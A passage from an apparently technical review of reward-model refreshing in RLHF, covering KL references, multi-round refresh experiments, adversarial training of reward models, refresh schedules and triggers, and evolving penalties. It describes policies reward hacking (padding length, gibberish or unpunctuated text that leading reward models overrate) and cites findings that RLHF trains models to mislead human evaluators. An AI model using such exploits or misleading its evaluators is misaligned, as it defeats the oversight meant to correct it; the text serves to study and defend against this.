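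Any setting that depends on the reward scale needs checking too. A length penalty that cancelled the old reward model's length bias may be too large for the new one, and a fixed reward ceiling may now be lower than the scores of ordinary answers. PAR's reference answers can stay the same, but the new reward model has to score them again.

The choice of KL reference matters most. Suppose developers refit the straight-line reward model on answers of 300 to 500 tokens. The fitted slope is zero, which is correct because the best length is 400. If the reference is still the starting policy, the KL penalty now pulls answers back towards 200 tokens, because the flat reward does not oppose it. Answers stay near 400 if developers move the reference to the current policy.

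Moving the reference also carries old errors forward. By the optimum formula, a first stage with reward $r_1$ leads to $\pi_2\propto\pi_1\exp(r_1/\beta)$. A second stage that starts from $\pi_2$ and uses it as the reference leads to

$$\pi_3 \;\propto\; \pi_1\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1+r_2}{\beta}\right)$$

The old reward still counts in full after the reference moves, so the new reward has to cancel the old one's mistakes as well as guide further progress. If the reward model has not changed, moving the reference is the same as halving $\beta$. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a weaker KL penalty alone would explain their results, and found that it improved ordinary PPO but did not match their method. Practical training therefore departs from the ideal formula here.

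Methods differ in how they handle the reference. Cooper moves it to the current policy at every iteration. GARDO, described in the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), moves it gradually by averaging in each new version of the policy. Lang and colleagues instead go back to the original fine-tuned model after the refresh, and the periodic method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) restarts both the policy and the reward model, using all the labels collected so far. Restarting removes any exploits the old policy had learned, but developers then have to train the policy again at every refresh.

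## Does repeated refreshing stop exploitation?

Repeated refreshing substantially reduces overoptimisation, but it did not eliminate it in the most thorough test so far. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely train against one fixed reward model; they keep updating both the preference data and the reward model. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of such updates and varied how much each round carried over from earlier rounds.

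### The four-round experiment

They took their instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 or 160 million and the gold model 7 billion. Each round had four steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model marked the better response in each pair.
3. A new reward model, always starting from the same checkpoint, trained on these labels, with or without labels from earlier rounds.
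4. A policy trained against the resulting reward for 6,000 PPO steps.

The KL penalty was very weak ($\beta = 0.0001$), so policies could drift hundreds of nats from where they started. Wolf and colleagues ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. They compared several options for each of three design choices:

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Only the latest pairs; all pairs so far; a sample from all rounds, with the total size held constant |
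| Reward | The latest reward model; the average score of all reward models so far; their lowest score; a single model with their averaged weights |
| Starting policy | The supervised fine-tuned model; the last round's final policy; a blend of the last round's starting and final policies |

The blend averages the two policies' weights, $(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{end}}$, so a small $\eta$ undoes most of the last round's training.

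### What the rounds inherited

After a single round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the supervised model, and it went below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept positive gold scores even at high KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and a small gap remained after four.

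Training each reward model on all the labels so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Fresh responses explain part of the improvement over the first round. A reward model trained only on the latest pairs prevented the collapse, even though it had no more labels in round four than in round one (this configuration had only four seeds). Sampling the same number of pairs from all rounds did only slightly better, so the extra benefit of pooling probably came mostly from having up to four times as many labels. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and each round here added only 1,000.

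It's hard to say how much of the pooled result depended on collecting the labels in stages, because there was no control with a single round of 4,000 labels on the supervised model's responses.

Pooling also adds nothing to what a developer pays for labels. Over four rounds, the reward models train on 10,000 pairs in total instead of 4,000, but the number of new labels is the same.

Combining reward models helped less than pooling their data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or weights was about as good as using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, taking the average or lowest score came close to the pooled-data result by round four, but doing so requires running every reward model throughout policy training.

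The results depended heavily on the starting policy. When each round continued from the last round's final policy, the policy overoptimised again in round two, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. When each round restarted from the supervised model instead, with the data combined in the same way, scores improved every round. Blending gave steady gains on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

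Wolf and colleagues attribute the lack of recovery to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. When a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, training has little variation to select from. The new labels are probably also less useful, because comparing two almost identical answers gives the reward model little information.

This seems to conflict with Ackermann and colleagues' results, where moving the KL reference to the current policy at each stage helped. The results may differ because Wolf and colleagues ran every round for its full 6,000 steps under a very weak KL penalty, so a policy could be badly damaged before the next round started from it. Restarting from the initial policy is safer when a developer can't tell whether the current one has overoptimised. There is less reason to restart if each round stops early enough.

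### Errors that an average score hides

A reward model can have the right average score and still be badly wrong about a few responses. Suppose the gold model gives each of 100 equally likely responses a score of 1, while the reward model gives 95 of them 0.8 and the other five 4.8. Both averages are 1. But with $\beta = 0.5$, the five overrated responses make up 99% of the optimal policy's output.

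Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how much more the errors at the top matter. They assume that the reference policy's gold scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model assigns the same set of scores but may put the responses in the wrong order. The KL divergence of the optimal policy then depends only on $\beta$, and its win rate against the reference policy is

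$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $g(u)$ is the gold score of a response that the reward model scores at $u$. The table applies this formula to three reward models.

| Reward model | Accuracy on random pairs | Win rate, β = 0.2 | Win rate, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order throughout | 100% | 81% | 95% |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 75% | 79% | 95% |
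| Top half in reverse order | 75% | 63% | 55% |

The two faulty reward models would get the same accuracy on a fixed test set of pairs from the reference policy. Training with one works almost as well as training with a perfect reward model, but training with the other loses most of the gain, and more of it as optimisation gets stronger.

To look beyond averages, Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of reward-model and gold scores on 2,000 held-out instructions. They rescaled each set of scores to mean 0 and variance 1 and computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

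$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,g)]$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are independent draws from the reward model's scores, $g$ and $g'$ are draws from the gold scores, and $k$ is near 1 for similar scores and near 0 for distant ones. If the two distributions match, the result is zero.

The discrepancy was small while the policy's responses resembled those in the latest preference data. It rose again at high KL divergence in every round, most rapidly in the first round. So the reward model was still inaccurate where the policy had been optimised most, even in rounds where the average scores had moved closer together.

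MMD ignores which response gets which score, so a low MMD does not prove that a reward model is good. If the gold scores are symmetric around their mean, a reward model that ranks every pair backwards can have an MMD of zero. Training on only the latest data gave a consistently low MMD in the final round, but lower gold scores than pooling.

### Why some overoptimisation remains

Each round of labels covers only a small share of the responses the policy might give, and policy training tends to find the reward model's remaining errors. The next refresh can correct those errors, but the policy may already be moving towards others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a test in which a reward model was retrained on about 15,000 pairs that showed the previous model's exploits. A policy still exploited the retrained model, mostly in different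 ways.

More labels do not help if the reward model is too simple to fit them. The straight-line reward model from the earlier length example has a slope of zero when fitted to equal numbers of short-answer and long-answer pairs, so it gives a 200-token answer the same score as a better 400-token answer.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, tested how the reward model's capacity and memory affect training in a toy problem. The policy chose a point in ten-dimensional space, and the true reward had a sharp peak. The reward model was a small neural network, updated 4,000 times, once after each short burst of policy training. With two layers of 32 units and a memory of the last 50 samples, the policy remained far from the peak. Widening the layers to 256 units largely solved the problem. Keeping every past sample also brought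 the policy close to the peak, even with the small network, but a memory of 500 samples did not reliably help. This supports pooling data across rounds for a reason other than the number of labels in each round, because a reward model that discards old data may lose its earlier corrections.

They also propose making the policy take account of the next refresh. In its simplest form, the method replaces the current score $r_t$ with

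$$r_t + \gamma\,(r_t - r_{t-1})$$

where $r_{t-1}$ is the previous reward model's score for the same response. If a refresh has just lowered a response's score from 3 to 2.5, the old model probably overrated it, and with $\gamma = 2$ its reward drops further, to 1.5.

Gauthier and colleagues tested a version of this for preference pairs on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. It beat ordinary repeated refreshing on 242 questions, lost on 201 and tied on 374, which is a small lead from a single training run. The simulated judge was also crude, since it scored each response by the probability that a frozen copy of the same Llama model assigned to it.

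Repeated rounds are also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which retraining converges if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Policy optimisation can violate this condition. Suppose $\beta = 0.0001$ and two responses start out equally likely. If one scores 0.01 points higher, the optimal policy produces it $e^{100}$ times as often as the other. If a refresh then makes it score 0.01 points lower, the optimal policy switches almost entirely to the other response. Real training stops long before this optimum, so its swings are smaller.

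### Finding errors before the policy does

An ordinary refresh corrects an error only after the policy has found it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead train a separate policy to look for errors in advance. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a target reward model $R_1$ and a second reward model $R_2$ as a check:

1. The attacking policy learns to maximise $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, but only for responses that $R_1$ scores above the supervised model's average for that prompt. All other responses get a much lower reward.
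2. A filter keeps the attacks on which the two reward models disagree far more than they do on ordinary responses.
3. Each attack becomes the rejected answer in a new preference pair. The preferred answer is a response from the supervised model that $R_1$ scores above average.
4. A new reward model trains from scratch on the original data and about 1,000 of these pairs, and the attack starts again.

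The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12. To see why it has to be large, suppose one response scores 5 on $R_1$ and 2 on $R_2$, while another scores 0.5 and −2. With $\lambda = 1$, the attacker's reward $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is higher for the first response (3 against 2.5), although both models rate that response highly and it may be good. With $\lambda = 10$, the rewards are −15 and 20.5, so the attacker is rewarded for finding responses that $R_2$ rates as bad.

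Nobody labels the new pairs, so the method depends on strong disagreement indicating poor quality. In a simulation with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 for the attacker's responses but only −0.05 for ordinary ones. Disagreement can therefore expose extreme failures, but it is little help in judging which of two ordinary responses is better. This is also a reason to doubt penalties on ensemble disagreement during normal policy training.

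The attacks worked on three leading public reward models. Human annotators confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for NVIDIA's 70-billion model and 79% for NVIDIA's 340-billion model. Each model had a different weakness. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to text without punctuation.

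Bukharin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on real preference data, and it kept improving for two to three times as many steps with the hardened reward model as with an ordinary one. In the simulation, however, the best gold score rose only slightly. As with PAR, the main benefit was that training could run longer before the policy exploited the reward model. Two rounds of attacks gave the best results, and adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

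Like an ensemble, Adv-RM misses errors that its reward models share. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ both overrate length, padding raises both scores, so the attacker isn't rewarded for using it. The attacks are also cruder than the exploits a policy usually learns. In the simulation, only about 8% of responses from a deliberately overoptimised policy counted as successful attacks, because most were decent answers with quirks such as too much formatting. Hardening a reward model against gibberish may do little about such quirks.

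Later work uses the same idea in other ways. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* pits an opponent against a model that checks reasoning step by step, because a checker trained on a fixed set of mistakes falls behind as the model solving the problems improves. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model frozen. One policy attacks it, and an auditor learns to recognise the attacks from the reward model's internal representations. During RLHF, the auditor lowers the reward for suspicious responses.

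### Errors that come from the judges

Wolf and colleagues' simulation uses the same gold model to supply the labels and measure the result, so a policy that learns to satisfy the gold model's biases appears to improve.

Suppose the true value of an answer is again $x - x^2/8$, where $x$ is its length in hundreds of tokens, but the judges overrate length by 0.5 points per 100 tokens. Their scores then follow $1.5x - x^2/8$, which peaks at 600 tokens instead of 400.

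| Length in tokens | True value | Judges' rating |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 600 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 800 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Even with perfect refreshing and unlimited labels, the policy's answers would grow from 200 tokens to 600. The judges' rating would rise throughout, but the answers' true value would end where it began. This is still better than keeping the first reward model, which would push the answers past 800 tokens. Refreshing therefore limits the damage to what the judges' own errors cause.

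Experiments suggest that RLHF can teach a model to mislead the people who label its outputs, which new labels from the same people may not correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured human approval and correctness separately. RLHF raised approval by 9.4% and 6.0% in two question-answering setups and by 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely improved. Evaluators also marked wrong answers as correct with high confidence more often after RLHF. Policies trained on the true reward misled them far less. The experiment did not test repeated refreshing, but the same evaluators, asked for new labels, would have marked many of those wrong answers as correct again.

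AI judges have the same problem. In the attacks on NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model, a 405-billion-parameter Llama judge recognised the attacking response as worse in only 24% of pairs, compared with 83% for the human annotators. A refresh that used this judge's labels would leave many of the errors in place. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots, and they cite evidence that reward signals a model generates entirely on its own often fail to produce a reliable evaluator.

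More rounds cannot reveal such a bias if the same judges do the testing. Developers need a measure of quality that they keep out of the refresh labels, such as answer keys or ratings from experts with enough time to check the facts. If the ordinary judges' ratings keep rising while that measure stays flat, the policy is probably learning to please the judges.

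## How often should a reward model be refreshed?

Several refreshes are better than none when each one brings new labels, but the evidence does not show which interval is best. Of the two experiments that compared intervals, one did best with the most frequent updates and the other with the least frequent. But they refreshed the reward model in very different ways, and both changed other parts of training along with the interval.

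### Frequent updates with new labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports the larger of the two experiments. Each training method started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and received up to 200,000 preference labels, in batches of 64. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the raters. It converted its scores for two responses into the probability that each would win, then chose at random using those probabilities, so the lower-scoring response sometimes won. The same simulator compared the trained policies with the starting model on 1,000 new prompts, so the results cannot show whether the policies exploited the simulator's errors.

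The researchers compared four methods:

| Method | When the reward model changes | What else differs from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the labels | |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 labels (400 batches) | The latest policy writes the responses for the next labels. Both models then start again and train on all the labels so far |
| Online | After every 64 labels (one batch) | Both models continue from their current state. The policy update uses more response pairs and an "affirmative nudge" |
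| Exploring | After every 64 labels | The system estimates the reward model's uncertainty and asks for labels where it is greatest |

All three refreshed methods did much better than the offline one. The exploring method did best, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched the offline method with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that with a million labels it would match the offline method with a billion, but this extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they used. Update frequency alone can't explain either the measured or the projected saving in labels, because the exploring method updates no more often than the online one.

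The cleanest evidence for refreshing is the comparison between the offline and periodic methods, which train their models in the same way and differ mainly in which policy wrote the labelled responses. The periodic method trains a new reward model every 25,600 labels, or about eight over 200,000 labels. The researchers state that the improvement grows as the period shrinks, but they report no runs at other periods.

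Moving from periodic to online updating makes the interval 400 times shorter, but it also changes how the policy learns. In the periodic method, each policy update uses one random pair of responses to each of 64 prompts. The online method samples 16 responses per prompt and adds pairs that match a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. It does the same for another 64 prompts, so each update uses 256 pairs instead of 64, most of them chosen for a large gap in score. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning more from each reward model rather than from replacing it sooner.

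The nudge matters even more for interpreting the result. For a response $Y$ and an alternative $Y'$, the policy update changes the log-probability of $Y$ in proportion to

$$p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate that a rater would prefer $Y$, and $\epsilon$ is the nudge, a small positive number. Suppose $p$ is 0.6. Without the nudge, the two responses get signals of +0.1 and −0.1. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, they get +0.11 and −0.09.

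Without the nudge, the online policy's win rate eventually collapsed, even though the reward model was learning from new labels after every 64 comparisons. A lower learning rate only delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier checkpoint gave a worse policy than the nudge did.

Asghari and colleagues do not explain why the nudge works. If the responses came from the full policy, adding the same constant to every signal would have no effect on average. But they sample each token from the five most likely, so the nudge probably makes those tokens more likely and all others less likely. If so, it keeps the policy away from improbable text, much as a KL penalty would, and the collapse came at least partly from a fault in the policy update that no refresh schedule would have fixed.

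### Infrequent updates with old labels

Ackermann and colleagues tested the refresh interval on their summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy. They retrained the reward model after every 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 policy responses. The longest interval gave the best gold score, both at the end of training and at a given KL divergence. An interval of 10,000 did significantly worse. All these results come from a single seed, and results in this setting varied by about three points between seeds.

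The researchers' refreshes only reweighted the original labels, and the weights were so nearly equal that each new reward model trained on almost the same loss as the previous one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how quickly a reward model goes out of date. Changing the interval mostly changed how often they reset PPO's value network and moved the KL reference.

Both of these could penalise short intervals. If one assumes that a new value network is useless for its first 20,000 samples and accurate after that, the share of training that relies on a poor one grows quickly as the interval shrinks:

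| Interval in samples | Stages in a run of 300,000 samples | Share of samples with an inaccurate value network |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 | 20% |
| 50,000 | 6 | 40% |
| 25,000 | 12 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 100% |

Ackermann and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. Developers can avoid the problem by letting the value network adjust before updating the policy. One laboratory did this in 2024 when training a family of open chat models, freezing the policy for the first 50 iterations while the value network learned.

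Moving the KL reference also weakens the KL penalty a little more at each stage. Under the formula for the optimal policy, twelve stages with an unchanged reward would weaken it four times as much as three. The true effect is smaller because real stages stop well short of that optimum, but the runs still differed in more than the age of their reward models.

Shorter intervals looked better near the start of training, when the run with the longest interval was still using its first reward model. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that a shorter interval may work better when a developer can run only a few policy updates. When they extended the run with the longest interval, its win rate rose from 71.7% after three stages to 74.4% after four, but only to 74.9% after five. Wolf and colleagues' gains also levelled off after about three rounds, even though each round brought new labels.

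### Why the two results differ

One experiment measures the interval in labels and the other in policy samples. Converting the first interval to policy samples removes much of the conflict. In the periodic method, the policy trains on about 51,000 responses in the first round and about 400,000 in the last, because each round restarts the policy and trains it on all the prompts so far. So the best evidence that refreshing helps comes from intervals about as long as those Ackermann and colleagues favoured, or longer.

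The disagreement is over whether to refresh much more often than that. The online method updates its reward model after about 2,000 sampled responses, far below the shortest interval in the other experiment. It can do this because it keeps both models' current state and compares responses with each other, so it needs no value network. Its KL reference is a running average of recent policies, so the reference moves gradually instead of jumping at each refresh.

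The results are compatible if a refresh helps by adding new information and harms by disrupting the rest of training. Frequent refreshes would then work well with new labels and small updates, but badly with old labels and full resets. This is an inference, because neither experiment varied only the refresh interval.

A third experiment shows that refreshing more often cannot make up for a poor source of labels. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) concerns image-generating models that also judge their own outputs. With a frozen judge, the rank correlation between its verdicts and those of an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. The researchers then ran five rounds of 2,000 updates, retraining the judge at the end of each round on new samples it had labelled itself. The correlation recovered to 0.50 after the first refresh but only to 0.19 after the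 fourth, and it fell again within every round. Refreshing such a judge more often would only train it on more of its own mistakes.

### What frequent refreshing costs

Suppose a developer collects $N$ labels in $n$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model from scratch after each round, on all the labels so far. The first model trains on $N/n$ labels, the second on $2N/n$, and so on up to $N$. The total number of labels processed is

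$$\frac{N}{n}(1+2+\dots+n) = \frac{N(n+1)}{2}$$

With 200,000 labels, the totals are as follows:

| Reward models trained | New labels per round | Labels processed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 8 | 25,000 | 900,000 |
| 80 | 2,500 | 8.1 million |
| 3,125 | 64 | 313 million |

The periodic method also restarts the policy, so the compute for policy training grows by the same factor, 4.5 times with eight rounds. Policy training usually takes more compute than reward-model training because the policy generates responses one token at a time. Asghari and colleagues moved to incremental updates for this reason. Incremental updates train on each label once, so the total stays at 200,000 labels however often the reward model changes.

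Incremental updates are also risky, because a reward model trained only on new labels may lose its earlier corrections, as in Gauthier and colleagues' toy problem. A developer could mix each new batch with an equal number of labels drawn at random from all earlier rounds. This at most doubles the total, to 400,000, however many refreshes there are.

A developer can also limit retraining by refreshing the reward model each time the number of labels doubles. With 200,000 labels, that means training reward models at 25,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000. Those four models process 375,000 labels, compared with 900,000 for eight equal rounds, and the total always stays below twice the final number of labels. The schedule also puts most of the refreshes early, where the gains have been largest. Neither Asghari's team nor Ackermann's tested it, and it would be a poor choice if the policy kept changing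 quickly late in training.

Frequent refreshes can take up most of a run's time, even when they need little compute per label. Ackermann and colleagues needed 52 minutes on eight A100 GPUs for each refresh, 10 to compute the weights and 42 to train the reward model. Policy training took 507 minutes for 300,000 samples. Refreshing every 100,000 samples adds two refreshes, or 104 minutes. Refreshing every 25,000 would add eleven, or 572 minutes, which is longer than policy training took.

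Splitting a fixed budget of labels into more rounds also leaves fewer for each round. *PolicyLong* (2026) tested a similar trade-off, although it involves no reward model. It trains a language model to handle long documents and rebuilds the training data at intervals to suit the current model. Using a 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers varied the number of stages from one to five while keeping the total number of training tokens fixed. Going from one stage to two raised the average benchmark score by 1.18 points. Adding stages continued to help up to four, but a fifth did not. The researchers suggest that with more than four stages, each has too little data to learn from.

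The first reward model is the most likely to have too few labels, because later rounds can reuse the labels collected for it. If a usable first model needs at least the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found necessary, a developer with 200,000 labels can divide them into at most about 100 equal rounds, and probably far fewer.

When humans label the comparisons, labelling time may determine how often the reward model can be refreshed. If one comparison takes a minute, 25,600 of them take about 427 hours, or more than eight hours with 50 people working at once. The policy in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment trained on 100,000 samples in less than three hours. A developer who wants labels on the current policy's responses must either pause training or accept that the policy will have changed by the time the labels arrive.

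### What laboratories have done

Large developers have refreshed reward models for years, but their reports rarely include measurements of how much the timing mattered. In 2022, Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week with new human labels. Asghari and colleagues cite that work as evidence that periodic updates improve performance. Ackermann and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 in several rounds, each combining DPO with fine-tuning on the best sampled answers.

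The laboratory that froze its policy while the value network learned also separated urgent repairs from general improvement. It ran three rounds of RLHF for its 2024 chat models and refreshed the reward model in two ways:

- For quick repairs, developers looked for new exploits after each round. They then built preference pairs that showed the exploit, using responses from early and late in that round's training. They report that 20 to 100 such pairs were enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding a given exploit.
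- For general improvement, professional annotators compared responses from the starting model and from early and late policies. This took so long that each round used whatever labels were ready when it began, and these might not cover the latest policy.

The reward model's main training set has 2.4 million pairs, so if a hundred really are enough to repair a known exploit, such repairs can be made far more often than a full refresh. But the laboratory published no measurements of the repairs, such as how often the exploit came back or whether the policy moved to another one. The approach also depends on somebody noticing the exploit.

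The same developers made each refresh less disruptive by adding a term to the reward model's loss that kept scores between −5 and 5. Successive reward models then used a similar scale, so the developers did not have to retune the PPO settings that depend on it.

More recent systems update the evaluator during training instead of between rounds. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that judges its own answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for creative writing, by comparing them in pairs against written rubrics. During reinforcement learning, the developers continuously update this judge on the policy's latest answers to a separate set of prompts whose results a program can check. These updates require no human labels and always use data from the current policy.

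This relies on skill at judging maths and code carrying over to essays and advice. The developers say it does, but they report no comparison with a frozen judge. Checkable prompts can correct a judge that accepts wrong answers, but they help much less with errors of taste, such as overrating a flattering tone, because no program checks for those.

MiniMax recalibrated its reward model for open-ended tasks as soon as answers grew longer without a matching gain in task success or depth of reasoning, rather than in fixed rounds or continuously. The reward model preferred longer answers, and the developers had first tried to fix this before policy training, with more varied data, adversarial examples and changes to the model's design. These measures often failed once the policy began to optimise against the reward model, so the developers monitored length throughout training. They also shaped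 and clipped the rewards, so the effect of recalibration alone is unknown.

### Schedules and triggers

A fixed schedule is easy to plan, particularly when people supply the labels, but neither hours nor training steps reliably measure how far the policy has moved. Su and colleagues' video experiments show how much the safe interval can vary within one system. With a fixed reward model and no term to keep the generator close to real footage, videos began to blur after about 15 updates and collapsed by 100. With that term added, the motion score fell by only a fifth in the first 500 updates.

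The learning rate also affected how soon motion collapsed. In the runs that continually refitted the reward model without other safeguards, motion had collapsed by update 450 at the higher learning rate and by update 750 at a rate 2.5 times lower. A refresh interval that worked in one run may therefore be much too long in a run that learns faster.

A trigger starts a refresh when a measurement crosses a limit. The table lists five possible triggers and how researchers or developers have used each measurement.

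| Measurement | Needs new labels? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence since the last refresh | No | Researchers have linked it to overoptimisation, but the experiments above did not use it to time a refresh |
| Accuracy on newly labelled responses | Yes | *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* tracks a similar measure, with refreshes on a fixed schedule |
| Disagreement among reward models | No | Asghari and colleagues used it to choose which responses to label, not when to refresh |
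| Length growing faster than task success | Not where a program can check answers | MiniMax used it as a trigger, without a published comparison |
| Scores compared with those of trusted examples | No | Su and colleagues measured it to diagnose exploitation |

KL divergence is the easiest to add, because training code usually computes it already. If the developer moves the KL reference at each refresh, the KL penalty itself measures the distance since then. The hard part is choosing the limit. Importance weighting offers one estimate of how quickly old labels lose their value. Suppose the policy has moved $D$ nats, and the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities is normally distributed. After weighting, $N$ old pairs then give an estimate about as precise as

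$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{-4D}$$

pairs from the current policy. The 278,000 pairs in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment would be worth about 5,100 after one nat and only 93 after two.

That limit would be far too strict. Reward models generalise from old responses to new ones, and in Wolf and colleagues' first round the gold score did not collapse until the policy had moved about 200 nats. The right limit lies somewhere between these two values and depends on the reward model. KL divergence also counts every change equally, so a harmless change of style can reach the limit while a small change towards an exploit barely increases the divergence.

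Accuracy on new labels is the most direct test of whether the reward model still works, and checking it takes far fewer labels than a refresh. Suppose accuracy has fallen from 70% to 65%. With 300 new comparisons, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so the fall could be chance. With 1,000, it is about 1.5 points, and the fall is unlikely to be chance. A thousand labels is 4% of one round in the periodic method, and they can be added to the training data after the check.

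Repeated checks will also raise false alarms. If a developer refreshes whenever accuracy is two standard errors below its starting value, ten independent checks on a reward model whose accuracy hasn't fallen have about a 20% chance of triggering at least one unnecessary refresh. This risk is usually worth accepting, because an unnecessary refresh wastes some compute, while a missed one can ruin the policy.

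A reward model's accuracy can fall without the model getting worse, because a policy's answers to a prompt often become more alike during training and so harder for anyone to rank. If two raters agree on only 65% of the new pairs, a reward model that agrees with one of them 65% of the time is doing as well as a person. Having a second rater label part of the sample would distinguish harder pairs from a worse reward model. It would also help to include the highest-scoring responses, since errors there affect the trained policy most.

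Measuring disagreement among reward models requires no labels. Asghari and colleagues measure it by adding 100 small networks to a single reward model, which increases its size by less than 5%. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. Each small network predicts the chance that a rater would prefer the first response in a pair, and the researchers then collect a label for the pair on which these predictions vary most.

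This differs from picking the pairs whose average prediction is closest to 50%. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the variance is zero, and a label would provide little information. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a label will show that half of them are wrong. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

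The same measurement could trigger a refresh whenever average disagreement on the policy's responses rises above its early level. But Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement is a poor guide to the quality of ordinary responses. It also misses any error that the networks share, and the risk of shared errors is high here because all 100 networks are built on one language model.

Length is a good trigger because it catches the most common exploit even when every reward model shares the bias towards long answers. It works best in the form MiniMax used, which checks whether answers have grown longer without becoming more successful. Length alone would also trigger a refresh when a policy learned to give fuller answers to hard questions. Developers can monitor other known exploits in the same way, for example by tracking the share of answers that contain lists, but this kind of trigger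 misses anything they have not thought to measure.

Comparing the policy's scores with those of trusted examples is a less specific test. In their run with a fixed reward model, Su and colleagues found that generated videos scored 0.67 at the start and real ones 0.55. After 500 updates, the generated videos scored 0.75, although they contained less motion, while the real ones still scored 0.55. For a chat model, the trusted examples could be expert answers. A growing gap is a warning sign, but a real improvement in the policy would also produce one, so it is best to collect some labels before doing a full refresh.

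None of these studies compares a trigger with a fixed schedule in the same training run. Until one does, combining them is probably safest. The developer would track the cheap measurements continuously and label a small sample whenever one of them moves sharply. They would refresh the reward model if its accuracy on that sample had fallen, and in any case after some maximum interval, because an exploit may escape every measurement. The minimum interval depends on how long the labels take to arrive and how long any value network needs to settle. Developers may want a faster response to exploits that appear between refreshes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes one that leaves the reward model unchanged and updates a set of penalties while the policy trains.

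## Can penalties that change during training do the work of a refresh?

Penalties that change during training can partly replace a refresh. In the main test so far, a list of written penalties that changed during training kept answers improving for longer and needed no new human labels. But the penalties leave the reward model's errors in place, and that test did not compare them with a refresh based on new human judgements.

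The Dynalize method comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues at the health company Sword Health.

### How the list changes

Dynalize keeps the reward model fixed and charges the policy for each fault on the list:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's latest responses, two for each of 16 prompts. It also sees their reward-model scores, whether each one scored above its group's average, and the penalties already in force.
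2. It looks for faults in the above-average responses, because training already discourages the others. If it finds one, it writes a short description that a judge can check on a single response.
3. A new penalty needs evidence from at least two prompts. A second check discards it if an existing penalty covers the same fault. At most one penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every response against the whole list in one pass.
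5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the responses sampled at a step trigger it.

The training reward is

$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

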